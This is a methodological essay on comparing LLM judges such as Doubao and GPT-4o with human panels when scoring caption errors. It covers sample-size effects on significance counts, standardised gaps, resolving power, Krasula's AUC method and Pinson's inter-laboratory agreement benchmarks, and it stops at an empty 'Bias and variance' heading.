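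Interaction tests need a lot of data because they combine the uncertainty of two gaps. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* says that medical researchers sometimes use a 10% significance level for this reason, but should agree on it in advance. A non-significant interaction doesn't show that the judge matches people. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends an equivalence test on the difference between the two gaps. With a margin of 7.5 raw points, Doubao would fail this test on all six pairs in the text condition. Even its closest match, on age and gender errors, has a 90% interval from −3.6 to 9.9.

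### What to report

For each pair, a report should give both raters' gaps with confidence intervals, p-values before and after correction, the kind of decision, and the difference between the gaps. Stars and crosses in a table leave out most of this information. The report should also specify the random effects, the correction method, and the set of tests the correction covers.

For clothing-type and colour errors in the text condition, the entry would read as follows.

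| | Students | Doubao | Students − Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | 20.9 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
| 95% interval | 16.8 to 24.9 | 0.6 to 14.4 | 5.4 to 21.4 |
| Uncorrected p | < 0.00001 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| p after Holm's correction | < 0.00001 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Decision | false tie | | |

The published table marks Doubao's result with the same cross as the 3.3-point gap between clothing-type and age errors. The intervals show that Doubao probably scores clothing-type errors above colour errors, but the size of the difference is very uncertain with only eight photographs. Also publishing the individual scores would let other researchers add the missing random slopes and check whether the result holds for new photographs.

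## Telling a coarse judge from a small sample

Sun and colleagues conclude that Doubao does not distinguish types of error as clearly as people do, because the students' scores differed significantly on 11 of 12 pairs of error types, over the text and image conditions together, and Doubao's on only six. But in each condition, the 25 students gave 200 scores per error type and Doubao's three runs gave 24. A fair comparison requires the same number of scores per error type from both raters.

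### Why the count depends on the sample

A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. Even if the students' 200 scores and Doubao's 24 were equally spread out, Doubao's standard error would be √(200/24), or about 2.9, times the students'. A gap of 1.5 standard errors for Doubao, well short of significance, would be 4.3 standard errors for the students.

The number of significant pairs keeps rising as data accumulate, until it includes every pair whose true means differ at all. It is therefore not what statisticians call a consistent estimate of how well a rater discriminates, which would settle on the true value. Gerkin and Castro (2015), in *The number of olfactory stimuli that humans can discriminate is still unknown*, found this problem behind a famous claim that people can distinguish at least a trillion smells. The claim was based on which sets of odour mixtures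 26 subjects could tell apart significantly more often than chance. With seven subjects, the same method would have given fewer than 5,000 smells, the lowest answer it allows. With 135 similar subjects, it would have given about 10²⁹, which is every mixture possible in the experiment.

Small human panels also look coarse. Pinson, in *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons*, analysed about 90 sets of ratings on a five-point scale to find the gap in mean score at which 95% of pairs differ significantly. That gap was about 0.5 points in carefully run tests with 24 people, and between 1.0 and 1.4 points with nine people.

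### Cutting the student panel to three

The published regression allows the caption comparison to be redone at the same sample size. It implies that the standard error of a difference is 2.08 points for the students, 3.52 for Doubao and 3.17 for GPT-4o. If the scores are independent, this standard error equals the standard deviation of individual scores times √(2/n), where n is the number of scores per error type. The standard deviation is therefore 20.8 points for the students (2.08 × √(200/2)), 12.2 for Doubao (3.52 × √(24/2)) and 11.0 for GPT-4o. Doubao's scores vary much less than the students', and its standard error is larger only because it has fewer scores.

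Suppose only three students had taken part, giving 24 scores per error type. The standard error of each gap would be 20.8 × √(2/24), or 6.0 points. The next table uses this standard error with the students' published gaps and applies Holm's correction to the six pairs in each condition.

| Rater | Scores per error type | Standard error | Significant pairs, text | Significant pairs, image | Total |
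|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 students | 200 | 2.1 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 students (calculated) | 24 | 6.0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Doubao | 24 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 3.2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The students' lead over Doubao shrinks from five pairs to one, so the finding that Doubao discriminates less clearly than people is largely due to sample size. In the text condition the students have no lead, because three students and Doubao would each separate three pairs. Both would separate gender errors from age errors and from clothing-type errors. The students would also separate clothing-type errors from colour errors, while Doubao also separates colour errors from gender errors.

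Doubao looks coarser than GPT-4o, which separated four more pairs with the same number of scores. Part of that difference comes from the choice of correction. With Tukey's method, the three students would separate seven pairs, Doubao six and GPT-4o eight.

The figure of seven comes from assuming that three students would show exactly the same gaps as all 25, but real groups of three would vary. In the text condition, for example, the students' gap between colour and gender errors was 12.8 points, or 2.1 standard errors for a group of three. Even if that is the true gap, a test with three students would have only about a 40% chance of finding it significant after correction.

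### Running the judge 25 times

The same arithmetic can make Doubao appear to separate quality levels more finely than people do. Suppose an analyst ran it 25 times on each caption and committed pseudoreplication by treating the resulting 200 scores per error type as independent. If Doubao's means and scatter stayed the same, the calculated standard error would fall to 1.2 points. Its smallest gap, 3.3 points, would then be 2.7 standard errors, and all 12 pairs would be significant.

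One of those pairs is clothing type and age in the image condition. The students treated these errors as about equally severe, but Doubao scored clothing-type errors 4.6 points lower than age errors. The extra runs would turn a correct decision into a false differentiation, which would look like an improvement in a simple count.

The table below repeats the calculation at several sizes, keeping each rater's means and scatter fixed.

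| Students or runs per caption | Scores per error type | Students | Doubao | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 24 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 | 48 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 80 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| 15 | 120 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| 25 | 200 | 11 | 12 | 10 |

With three scores per caption, GPT-4o separates the most pairs and Doubao the fewest. With 15 or more, the order reverses. The lower rows are unrealistic for the two models, because rerunning them on the same eight captions would not reduce their uncertainty this quickly. But an analyst who ignored that would get roughly these counts from ordinary software.

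GPT-4o stays at 10 because its two remaining gaps, both between colour and age errors, are small and run in the opposite direction from the students'. More runs cannot produce a correct decision for either gap. With about 30 runs, the gap in the image condition would become significant under the same naive analysis, giving a false ranking.

### Standardised gaps

Unlike the number of significant pairs, effect size doesn't systematically grow with the sample. For two categories, the effect size is the difference between their mean scores, measured in standard deviations of the rater's individual scores. I call this the standardised gap. The next table shows standardised gaps averaged over the text and image conditions. A positive gap means the rater put the two categories in the students' overall order. The p-values are from tests of whether the two raters' gaps differ.

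| Pair | Students (95% interval) | Doubao (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type − colour | 1.00 (0.86 to 1.14) | 0.55 (0.14 to 0.95) | 0.04 |
| Age − colour | 0.78 (0.64 to 0.93) | 0.60 (0.19 to 1.00) | 0.40 |
| Colour − gender | 0.49 (0.35 to 0.63) | 0.87 (0.46 to 1.28) | 0.08 |
| Type − gender | 1.49 (1.34 to 1.64) | 1.42 (0.99 to 1.84) | 0.75 |
| Age − gender | 1.27 (1.13 to 1.42) | 1.47 (1.04 to 1.90) | 0.40 |
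| Type − age | 0.22 (0.08 to 0.36) | −0.05 (−0.45 to 0.35) | 0.21 |

A generally coarse judge would have smaller standardised gaps than people for every pair. Doubao's gap is about half the students' between clothing type and colour, nearly twice theirs between colour and gender, and about the same between clothing type and gender. None of these differences is significant after correcting for six tests. Doubao's intervals are nearly three times as wide as the students', so fairly large differences in either direction remain possible.

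Separating two categories with 80% power, before any correction, takes about 15.7/d² independent scores per category, where d is the standardised gap between them. Separating clothing-type errors from colour errors therefore takes 16 scores per category from students or 53 from Doubao. Separating colour errors from gender errors takes 66 from students but only 21 from Doubao.

Averaging the six standardised gaps within each condition reveals something that the counts hide.

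| Rater | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Doubao | 1.10 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

In the text condition, Doubao has the largest average gap but separated fewer pairs than GPT-4o. It scored gender errors far below the other three types and put those three close together, so half its gaps are very large and half are small. GPT-4o spaced its categories more evenly, so one of its gaps is far over the threshold and four others are just over it. With images, Doubao's average gap is about half of GPT-4o's. Doubao therefore seems weaker than GPT-4o mainly at judging captions against photographs. However, the regression uses a single standard deviation for each rater across both conditions, so these averages would be misleading if Doubao's scores were more scattered in one condition than in the other.

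### How far to trust the recalculation

These results are reconstructed from summary figures. They assume that, apart from general severity and differences between photographs, scores are independent and have the same scatter for every type of error. The real data probably break this assumption for both people and models.

Students may disagree about how much worse one error is than another. If they varied as much as the volunteers in the 2020 study, with a standard deviation of about 18 points, the standard error for three students would be about 10 points instead of 6. Three students would then separate about three pairs instead of seven, while the full panel would still separate 10. Sample size would therefore affect the students' count even more.

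The models' three scores for each caption may also be very similar. If all three were identical, each model would have only eight independent scores per error type, and Doubao would separate three pairs and GPT-4o two. The claim that Doubao is coarser than GPT-4o is therefore less well supported than the claim that sample size explains most of the students' lead over Doubao.

Three runs of a model give less information about a caption than scores from three students, because the runs repeat one model's opinion. An evaluator should therefore match the number of scores but also compare the raters at the sizes planned for actual use, such as ten people rating 50 photographs and a model judge run twice on each of 500.

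Every conclusion rests on only eight photographs, and a different eight could change which rater looks coarser. If the true gap between two errors varied across photographs as much as in the earlier design example, the choice of photographs alone would contribute a standard error of 4.2 points, more than the published standard error for either model.

### Drawing the curves from individual scores

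An evaluator who has the individual scores can replace these calculations with repeated subsampling, drawing many smaller samples from the data and testing each one. Video and graphics researchers already do this to compare ways of collecting human ratings. In *Comparison of subjective methods, with and without explicit reference*, Nehmé, Farrugia and colleagues (2019) had 30 people rate 80 distorted versions of 3D objects in virtual reality. Each person used two methods in separate sessions, one showing the distorted object alone and the other beside the original. For every subset of three or more people in each group, the researchers counted how many of the 3,160 pairs of objects differed significantly.

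Among people who began with the objects shown alone, separating 53% of the pairs took at least 14 raters when the objects were shown alone, but only seven when the original was shown as well. Someone who had tested the first method on 14 people and the second on seven would have concluded that they were equally precise.

For a comparison of people and a judge, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose several sample sizes, such as 10, 20, 40 and 80 photographs, and a number of scores per caption.
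2. At each size, draw photographs at random and keep all the captions of each photograph together. Draw the same number of human raters and judge runs.
3. Apply the same significance test and the same correction to both raters. Record which pairs each one separates, and in which direction.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, then plot the average number of separated pairs against sample size, with a band containing the middle 95% of the results.

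If there are few raters, the evaluator can test every group instead of drawing groups at random. Twenty-five students can form 2,300 groups of three, so a computer could quickly find the share of groups that separate more pairs than Doubao does.

Using the same test for both raters matters because different tests can favour one of them. Pinson points out that resolving power, an older measure of video metrics, used t-tests for people and confidence intervals for the metric, which favoured people.

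Sampling photographs as well as runs shows how the result depends on the number of items. *Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026) does this for measures of search results. It drew 300 random samples of queries at each size from 25 to 2,000 and tested 66 pairs of search systems in every sample. For each pair, it recorded the smallest size at which at least 80% of the samples showed a significant difference, or infinity if no size met that threshold. These figures are more useful to a developer than a total because they identify which comparisons a judge can make with few items and which it can hardly make at all. They could also help determine whether LLM judges can reliably detect small but meaningful differences between strong search systems, which *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* calls an open question.

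Researchers who evaluate search engines call a measure's ability to separate pairs of systems its discriminative power. *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics* (2023) plots the p-values for all pairs as a curve instead of counting those below 0.05, so a pair at 0.049 and one at 0.051 look almost the same. The curve reduces dependence on the threshold but not on sample size, and it doesn't show whether the measure favours the right system in each pair.

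### Reading the curves

Comparing at a single matched sample size is not enough, because a difference in discrimination may appear only in larger samples. In *Perceptual Evaluation on Audio-visual Dataset of 360 Content* (2022), small panels discriminated about equally well between audio clips and between video clips, but as the panels grew, the share of separated pairs rose faster for video.

A curve that levels off as the sample grows suggests that more data of the same kind will add little. *ARIQA-3DS* (2026) found this pattern for people rating augmented-reality images, using 100 random draws at each panel size from two to 36. Nehmé and colleagues found that, with the method that shows raters the original, 15 people separated 66% of pairs, 20 people 70%, 25 people 73% and 30 people 75%. They suggested 24 people as a good compromise.

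The bands around a curve can be misleadingly narrow near its right-hand end. When each sample includes nearly all the raters, the samples are almost identical, so the band narrows to nothing at the full panel size even though uncertainty about other possible raters remains. Drawing with replacement, so that the same rater can appear more than once in a sample, largely avoids this problem.

If the judge's curve is lower than the panel's but still rising, the judge may need more items. If it has levelled off while the panel's is still rising, the judge probably either fails to distinguish the systems in the remaining pairs or ranks them in the wrong order. Han and Kim found both patterns when they drew 25, 50 or 100 contests per pair of chatbots from the human votes and from each judge's verdicts. For each of 23 pairs, they looked for the smallest sample size at which at least 95% of samples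 favoured the same system as the full set of human votes.

| Source | 25 contests | 50 | 100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (same result for each) | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

On eight pairs, Haiku and Flash-Lite needed fewer verdicts than people needed votes, because their verdicts were less noisy than single human votes. Opus failed on eight pairs at every sample size tested. It either favoured the wrong system, which more verdicts would not fix, or came too close to a tie. The comparison slightly favours the human votes, since the human samples came from the same votes that defined the right answer.

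The result can also be reported as the size of the human panel that the automated judge matches. Tang and Qu scored models and human panels of one, three and five against the remaining human judges. Some models agreed with the majority more often than panels of five did on the English sentence pairs, but no model was better than a single person at finding mislabelled pairs.

Pinson applied the same idea to video metrics. In simulations, 24 people from three laboratories provided the standard, and between one and 12 people from a fourth laboratory served as an informal panel, which treated every difference in mean score as real. One person typically made a false ranking in 10 to 13% of comparisons, and three people did so in 6 to 8%. Two of eight video metrics did worse than one person, with false-ranking rates of 19% and 22%. Pinson warns against comparing metrics by the number of people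 they match, because a small change in the error rate can greatly change that number.

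## Score thresholds and the standard set by a second human panel

Video researchers were measuring how finely an automated rater separates quality levels about two decades before language models became judges. Their raters are metrics, programs that score a video clip, often by comparing it with the undistorted original. US telecommunications companies wanted to write these scores into contracts, so they needed to know how far apart two scores must be before viewers reliably see a difference in quality. Researchers later measured how well a second group of viewers would have done at the same task. The comparison matters because an automated judge may disagree with one human panel no more than a second panel would.

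### Resolving power

*Accuracy and cross-calibration of video quality metrics* (Brill, Lubin and colleagues, 2004) defined a metric's resolving power as the smallest difference in its scores for which people's average ratings differ significantly. *Method for specifying accuracy and cross-calibration of Video Quality Metrics* (2004), a standard from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) known as J.149, adopted this approach, which requires a set of clips that both the metric and a panel of viewers have scored.

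1. For each clip, list the metric's score, the number of viewers, and the mean and variance of their ratings.
2. Convert the mean ratings to a scale from 0 (no impairment) to 1 (the most impairment). Fit a curve that converts the metric's scores to the same scale without changing their order.
3. For every pair of clips, divide the difference in mean rating by its standard error. Convert the result into p, the probability that viewers' true average ratings put the two clips in the metric's order.
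4. Plot p against the size of the metric's difference for all the pairs.
5. Divide the range of differences into 19 overlapping bands, each a tenth of the range wide, and average p within each band.
6. Draw a curve through the averages.
7. Choose a confidence level, such as 0.95, and read off the difference at which the curve reaches it.

In step 3, p is 0.5 if viewers rated both clips the same, close to 1 if they clearly agreed with the metric about which is worse, and close to 0 if they clearly disagreed.

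Brill and colleagues tried this on PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), an old and simple measure of how far a clip's pixels differ from the original's, and JNDmetrix, a commercial product designed around the smallest differences people can notice. At 95% confidence, the resolving power was 0.20 for PSNR and 0.18 for JNDmetrix, or about a fifth of the scale. At 90%, the order reversed, with 0.14 for PSNR and 0.15 for JNDmetrix, so neither metric was clearly finer.

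Because the curve shows an average, the metric may still be wrong about some pairs whose score difference is above the threshold. For example, the average would be 0.95 if viewers firmly agreed with the metric on 95% of pairs and firmly disagreed on the other 5%. Brill and colleagues suggested a stricter threshold as a future improvement. It would be the smallest difference above which at least 95% of pairs individually reach a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

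The fitted curve in step 2 also lets the threshold vary along the metric's original scale. If a judge gives all good captions scores between 85 and 95, a 3-point gap there may matter as much to people as a 10-point gap lower down.

Resolving power shows how large a metric's gap must be before people see a difference. Unlike the significance tests in earlier sections, it doesn't show whether the gap is larger than the metric's own random variation. Conventional metrics have no such variation, since they give the same clip the same score every time. A language model's scores can vary, so an evaluator of a language-model judge has to check both. In the text condition of the caption experiment, the students found significant differences between all six pairs of error types, and Doubao ordered every pair the same way. Even Doubao's smallest gap, 3.3 points, therefore corresponded to a difference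 that people saw, but its scores were too variable to show that the gap was real.

### Choosing a threshold

Raising the threshold turns more pairs into ties, so the metric makes fewer false differentiations and false rankings but more false ties. Brill and colleagues plotted how often each kind of decision occurs at every possible threshold. They considered false ties the least harmful error and false rankings the most harmful, and suggested picking the threshold with the most correct decisions or the lowest weighted total of errors.

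*Confidence Intervals for Subjective Tests and Objective Metrics* (Pinson, 2020) gives figures that show this trade-off for 13 sets of clips. The Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG), an international body that tests metrics, used these clips in a validation study. Scores run from 1 to 5, and H is the anonymous label of the most accurate metric.

| Metric | Gaps treated as ties | Correct decisions | False ties | False differentiations | False rankings |
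|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | none | 67% | 0% | 27% | 6% |
| H | up to 0.48 | 72% | 12% | 14% | 2% |
| H | up to 0.80 | 70% | 21% | 7% | 1% |
| PSNR | none | 63% | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| PSNR | up to 0.52 | 63% | 23% | 12% | 3% |
| PSNR | up to 0.88 | 57% | 35% | 6% | 1% |

A moderate threshold increases the number of correct decisions H makes, because people also saw no difference between many of the pairs that now count as ties. It does not improve PSNR's overall result, because the new false ties cancel out the errors avoided.

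The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. If all errors are equally serious, the middle threshold is best for H. If a false differentiation is twice as bad as a false tie, and a false ranking five times as bad, the highest threshold is best for both metrics. But false ties can be serious too. If a team uses a judge to check whether each revision of a captioning system is an improvement, false ties would lead it to discard real improvements.

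### Why the industry rejected resolving power

Pinson reports that industry and specialists rejected resolving power because its thresholds were so large that even the best metric seemed to have almost no practical value. The human panels in VQEG's first television tests, whose ratings Brill and colleagues used, could distinguish much smaller differences in quality. With 67 to 70 viewers, about 95% of pairs differed significantly once their mean ratings were 5 to 8 points apart on a 100-point scale. The two metrics needed a difference equivalent to 18 to 20 points, although the definitions are not quite the same.

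Pinson also found three design faults. One, discussed earlier, is the use of t-tests for people but confidence intervals for metrics. Another is that the result depends on the dataset, including its range of quality and number of viewers. Suppose two clips differ by 0.1 in mean rating, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 15 viewers, p is about 0.91. With 60 viewers, it is above 0.99, so adding viewers can lower the threshold even though the metric hasn't changed.

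The remaining fault is assuming that human tests are perfect. Every disagreement counts against the metric, even where a second group of viewers would also have disagreed with the first. The error plot failed to catch on because it offered many thresholds and no rule for choosing one.

### Krasula's method

In *On the accuracy of objective image and video quality models* (2016), Krasula, Fliegel and colleagues proposed a way to evaluate metrics without choosing a threshold. The evaluator first uses the human ratings to sort pairs of items into "different" (a significant difference) and "similar" (no significant difference), then runs two analyses.

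The "different or similar" analysis uses the size of the metric's gap and ignores its direction. If the metric works well, its gaps should be larger for the different pairs. The evaluator moves a threshold from high to low and plots the share of different pairs with gaps above it against the share of similar pairs with gaps above it. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen different pair has a larger gap than a randomly chosen similar pair. An AUC of 0.5 means the metric separates the two groups no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

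The "better or worse" analysis uses only the different pairs and takes into account which item people preferred. It also produces an AUC, along with the percentage of pairs in which the metric gives that item the higher score.

This method never penalises a metric for how it orders two items that people couldn't tell apart. *Quality Assessment of DIBR-synthesized views* (2019) points out that the evaluator also doesn't have to fit the metric's scores to human scores and can easily combine pairs from several datasets. *Perceptual Image Quality Assessment through Spectral Analysis of Error Representations* (2018) combined all its image databases this way. Compressing the scale uniformly doesn't change either AUC, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the order of the gaps unchanged.

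Ling, Baveye and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Better Quality Assessment of High-Quality Videos*, applied the method to four metrics. In their study, 72 people rated ten-second clips in high definition (HD) and ultra-high definition (UHD), with 24 in each session. They split the clips into lower and higher quality at an average rating of 3 out of 5. These are the AUCs for VMAF, a metric that streaming companies commonly use.

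| Clips | Different or similar | Better or worse |
|---|---|---|
| HD, lower quality | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| HD, higher quality | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| UHD, lower quality | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| UHD, higher quality | 0.63 | 0.63 |

When viewers saw a difference between two HD clips, VMAF was good at identifying the better one. The gap between the clips' VMAF scores was a much poorer guide to whether viewers saw a difference at all. A rank correlation would mostly reflect VMAF's ability to pick the better clip and could easily hide this weakness.

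The method still depends on the human panel, because "similar" only means that this panel found no significant difference. In Ling and colleagues' study, where people saw the original before each distorted clip, 81.4% of HD pairs differed significantly. In an earlier study, where people rated each clip by itself, only 46.7% did. The rating method may explain only part of the gap, because the studies used different clips and experts had helped choose those in Ling and colleagues' study to include noticeable differences. Even so, a metric would be tested on a very different set of "similar" pairs in each study.

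### How often two human panels agree

Pinson directly measured disagreement between people, using 88 comparisons in which two laboratories had run the same rating test. Pinson ran a t-test on each laboratory's ratings for every pair of clips. Neither laboratory was the standard, so Pinson counted agreements and disagreements instead of correct decisions and errors.

Pinson's 2020 report, which used 90 comparisons, gives the average percentages of pairs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

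| Outcome | Wide range of quality (66 comparisons) | Narrow range (24 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the same difference | 63% (47–77%) | 45% (24–65%) |
| Neither finds a difference | 17% (10–29%) | 28% (17–48%) |
| Only one finds a difference | 19% (10–31%) | 26% (19–38%) |
| They find opposite differences | 0.17% (0–0.95%) | 0.32% (0–1.82%) |

Two competent laboratories almost never reach statistically significant results in opposite directions. Pinson concluded that a rate of such disagreements above 0.31% is unusual enough to investigate, and that a rate above 1% indicates a difference in method, test conditions or participants. In the one laboratory comparison above 1%, participants may have written scores in the wrong place on paper forms.

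Chance alone would rarely lead two laboratories to favour different clips. If two clips were equal in quality, each laboratory would have a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring the first and a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring the second. The chance that the laboratories would favour different clips is therefore 2 × 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.13%, and it is lower still if the clips differ in quality. A judge that makes false rankings on several per cent of pairs therefore almost certainly disagrees with people systematically.

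In a typical comparison, only one of the two laboratories finds a significant difference on about a fifth of pairs. The share can reach 31% when the clips cover a wide range of quality. A judge with some false ties may therefore do no worse than a second human panel.

The upper limit of 31% partly reflects sample size, because it comes from comparing a panel of nine people with one of 34. In the same study, panels of 24 or 25 people differed in this way on only 10 to 16% of pairs. That study, which used 60 clips, also supplied 45 of the 66 comparisons with a wide range of quality, so the averages may not represent other kinds of material.

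The rating task can affect results more than the choice of laboratory. In two studies of video for emergency services, first responders rated every clip on a five-point scale and also marked it as acceptable or unacceptable. Although the same people gave both sets of answers, the two sets produced opposite significant results on 7.6% and 7.8% of pairs. *Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing* (2025) likewise found that rating clips singly and comparing them with a reference often led to significantly different conclusions. Rating clips singly took about half the time and gave less scattered scores, but the lower scatter did not make its conclusions more trustworthy. For clips made from good originals, comparison with a reference fully agreed with direct tests of one version against another, at least when choosing between encodings at the same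 bitrate.

Raters' expertise can also affect how many ties a panel finds. In 12 comparisons, Pinson saw no evidence that experts and lay raters ranked clips differently. But in two collections of videos, one medical and one about noise removal, experts found 20 to 40% fewer ties. In a third collection, of emergency-service footage, the two groups found about the same number, possibly because the lay raters worked in related fields. The same judge could therefore have many more false ties when experts set the standard than when lay raters do.

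### Limits based on human disagreement

Pinson used these results to choose a threshold for metrics, called the metric's confidence interval. This is the score gap at which false rankings and false differentiations together make up 16.5% of pairs. One percentage point is for false rankings, matching the highest rate of opposite results Pinson accepted between laboratories. The other 15.5 points are for false differentiations. Pinson accepted that only one laboratory might find a difference on up to 31% of pairs, and split that figure equally between false differentiations and false ties. To treat people and metrics alike, Pinson also used a fixed threshold for people in this calculation, counting a gap of 0.5 points on the five-point scale as a difference. A careful test with 24 people can detect a gap of about that size.

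A metric that stays within this error limit might still agree with people too rarely. Simple agreement rates are hard to compare between datasets, however, because a narrow range of quality produces more ties. Pinson therefore combined the two kinds of agreement into a score called concur:

concur = √(share of pairs with the same difference) + 1.2 × (share of pairs with an agreed tie)

With the averages in the table above, the formula gives 1.00 for the wide range of quality and 1.01 for the narrow range, so it removes most of the effect of range. Individual comparisons between laboratories scored from 0.91 to 1.05. Pinson considers a metric equivalent to a human test if it scores at least 0.91 when its own confidence interval serves as the threshold. In the VQEG study, H and two other metrics passed, a fourth narrowly missed with 0.909, and PSNR scored about 0.87.

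Pinson set no separate limit on false ties. Their frequency depends on the range of quality, so no figure could be defended, and Pinson considers them the least offensive error. The limits on the other outcomes also restrict false ties indirectly.

That restriction does little to rule out a coarse judge. The 2020 report also tried a stricter threshold, which allowed false rankings on at most 1% of pairs and false differentiations on at most 10%. One metric that passed the concur test at this threshold made correct rankings on 47% of pairs, false rankings on 1% and false ties on 26%. People found differences on 74% of pairs, so the metric missed 35% of the differences they found. A typical second laboratory would miss about 13%, assuming that each laboratory is equally likely to find a difference alone. An evaluator of language-model judges should report this percentage and compare it with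 the figure for a second human panel of similar size.

Pinson instead rated each metric by how many people it matched. The best metrics in VQEG's older tests matched three people and none matched six, while P.1204.5, a newer standard metric, matched nine. The result can vary greatly with the material. A measure of image sharpness did worse than one person on 10 of 15 datasets, but matched nine people on a set of document photographs that used text-recognition results in place of human ratings.

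### The two caption panels

The 2020 volunteers and the 2025 students give a rough human baseline for the caption experiment. The next table shows the difference in mean score for each pair of error types, with the students' text and image conditions combined. "n.s." marks a difference that was not significant after correction.

| Higher-scored error − lower-scored error | 2020 volunteers | 2025 students | Significant for |
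|---|---|---|---|
| Age − colour | 14.1 | 16.3 | both |
| Age − gender | 9.6 | 26.4 | both |
| Type − colour | 9.4 | 20.8 | both |
| Type − gender | 4.9 n.s. | 30.9 | students only |
| Colour − gender | −4.5 n.s. | 10.2 | students only |
| Type − age | −4.7 n.s. | 4.5 | students only |

The panels agree on three pairs and contradict each other on none. On the other three, only one panel found a significant difference. The counts are the same when only the students' text condition is used. In the image condition, the students also found no significant difference between clothing-type and age errors, so the panels agree on four pairs and differ in significance on two.

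The panels saw the errors differently, even though their results didn't contradict each other. They differ by 26 points on the gap between clothing-type and gender errors, because the students judged gender errors much more harshly. Even if the true gap varied across photographs by 12 points, as in the earlier design example, this difference would be more than three standard errors. Pinson mentions a similar case, in which people who rated images on two kinds of monitor almost never reached opposite results, although good images scored about 0.2 points higher on one kind.

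The panels can serve as a standard for each other and for the models. The next table gives the number of correct decisions out of six. "Text" and "image" refer only to the condition in which the students and models worked, because the volunteers always saw both the photograph and the correct caption.

| Rater | Students as standard, text | Students as standard, image | Volunteers as standard, text | Volunteers as standard, image |
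|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other human panel | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Doubao | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | – | 2 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | – | 2 | – |

If the students set the standard, no model does worse than the volunteers, and three models do better in the text condition. If the volunteers set it, only Doubao in the image condition does as well as the students. GPT-4o looks better or worse than a second human panel depending on which panel happened to set the standard, mainly because it separated three pairs that the students separated and the volunteers did not.

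A fairer test uses the three pairs that both panels separated, since the evidence for a real difference is strongest there. In the text condition, Doubao found one of these differences and the other three models found two. In the image condition, Doubao and GPT-4o each found two. With both conditions combined, Doubao found all three, while GPT-4o still missed the difference between colour and age errors. Ordinary disagreement between people does not easily explain this miss, because both panels separated that pair.

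The volunteers gave 427 scores per error type and the models gave only 24 in each condition, so the volunteers are not a size-matched baseline. The previous section's calculation for three students provides one. With all 25 students as the standard, those three would make 3 correct decisions in the text condition and 5 in the image condition, for a total of 8 out of 12. Doubao made 7 correct decisions and GPT-4o made 9. This baseline somewhat favors people, since real groups of three would vary.

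### What carries over to language-model judges

The basic comparison also works well for automated raters. An evaluator can count how often the rater agrees with one human panel and how often a second panel agrees with that same panel, keeping false rankings separate from false ties. Krasula's two analyses also work for any rater that gives scores.

Pinson's numerical limits don't apply here because they come mostly from tests with dozens or hundreds of clips, and therefore thousands of pairs. Four kinds of caption error give only six pairs. If one of these changes from a one-sided result to an agreed tie, concur rises by 0.2, which is more than the range of 0.91 to 1.05 that Pinson observed between laboratories. The two caption panels score 0.71 against each other with the students' text condition and 0.91 with the image condition, and such a change in one pair accounts for the difference.

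Six pairs are also too few to estimate how often a judge makes false rankings. A judge that avoids them on all six could still have a true rate as high as 39%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would require about 300 independent pairs without a false ranking. Twenty-five categories would give 300 pairs, but these would probably not be enough, because pairs that share a category are not independent.

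One solution is to compare individual captions, as video researchers compare individual clips. The 32 captions in each condition of the 2025 experiment form 496 pairs, and each caption has 25 human ratings. Anyone with the individual scores could apply Krasula's method to these pairs and count how often a judge and the students reach opposite results. The count would describe only these captions, not the four error types in general. Pinson warns that the methods apply to single files and would need further work for speech systems, whose scores are averages over several speakers. A score for an error type is also an average, taken over several captions.

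Pinson had to use a fixed threshold because very few video metrics estimate how much ratings of a clip would vary. A language-model judge can instead score the same item several times and many items of each kind, so an evaluator can estimate the judge's standard error and apply the same significance test to it as to people.

Metrics and model judges probably both make errors that cluster. When two laboratories test the same clips, their differences scatter fairly evenly around a straight line. A metric's errors tend to cluster because a metric that misreads one type of damage gets many clips wrong in the same way. GPT-4o's scores for colour errors seem to show the same pattern. An overall error rate could hide this, so the evaluator should also list the pairs on which the judge disagrees with both human panels.

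The best baseline is a second panel of similar people who rate the same items with the same instructions and scale. An evaluator who can afford only one panel of, say, 24 people can split it at random into two groups of 12. One group sets the standard, and the evaluator compares the decisions of the other group and of the judge with it, counting each kind of decision. Repeating this several hundred times with different splits gives an average count for each kind. Both groups follow the same instructions in the same laboratory, so they will usually agree more than two separate panels would. This makes the baseline fairly demanding, and a judge that falls slightly short of it may still agree with the panel as well as people from another laboratory would.

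## When the judge finds more differences than people do

An automated judge can also separate categories that a human panel does not. In the caption experiment, GPT-4o did this once, for clothing-type and age errors, when it could see the image. There may be a real difference that the panel had too few students to detect, or GPT-4o may consistently rate one type of error as milder when people don't. Counting significant pairs favors GPT-4o in both cases.

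### Bias and variance

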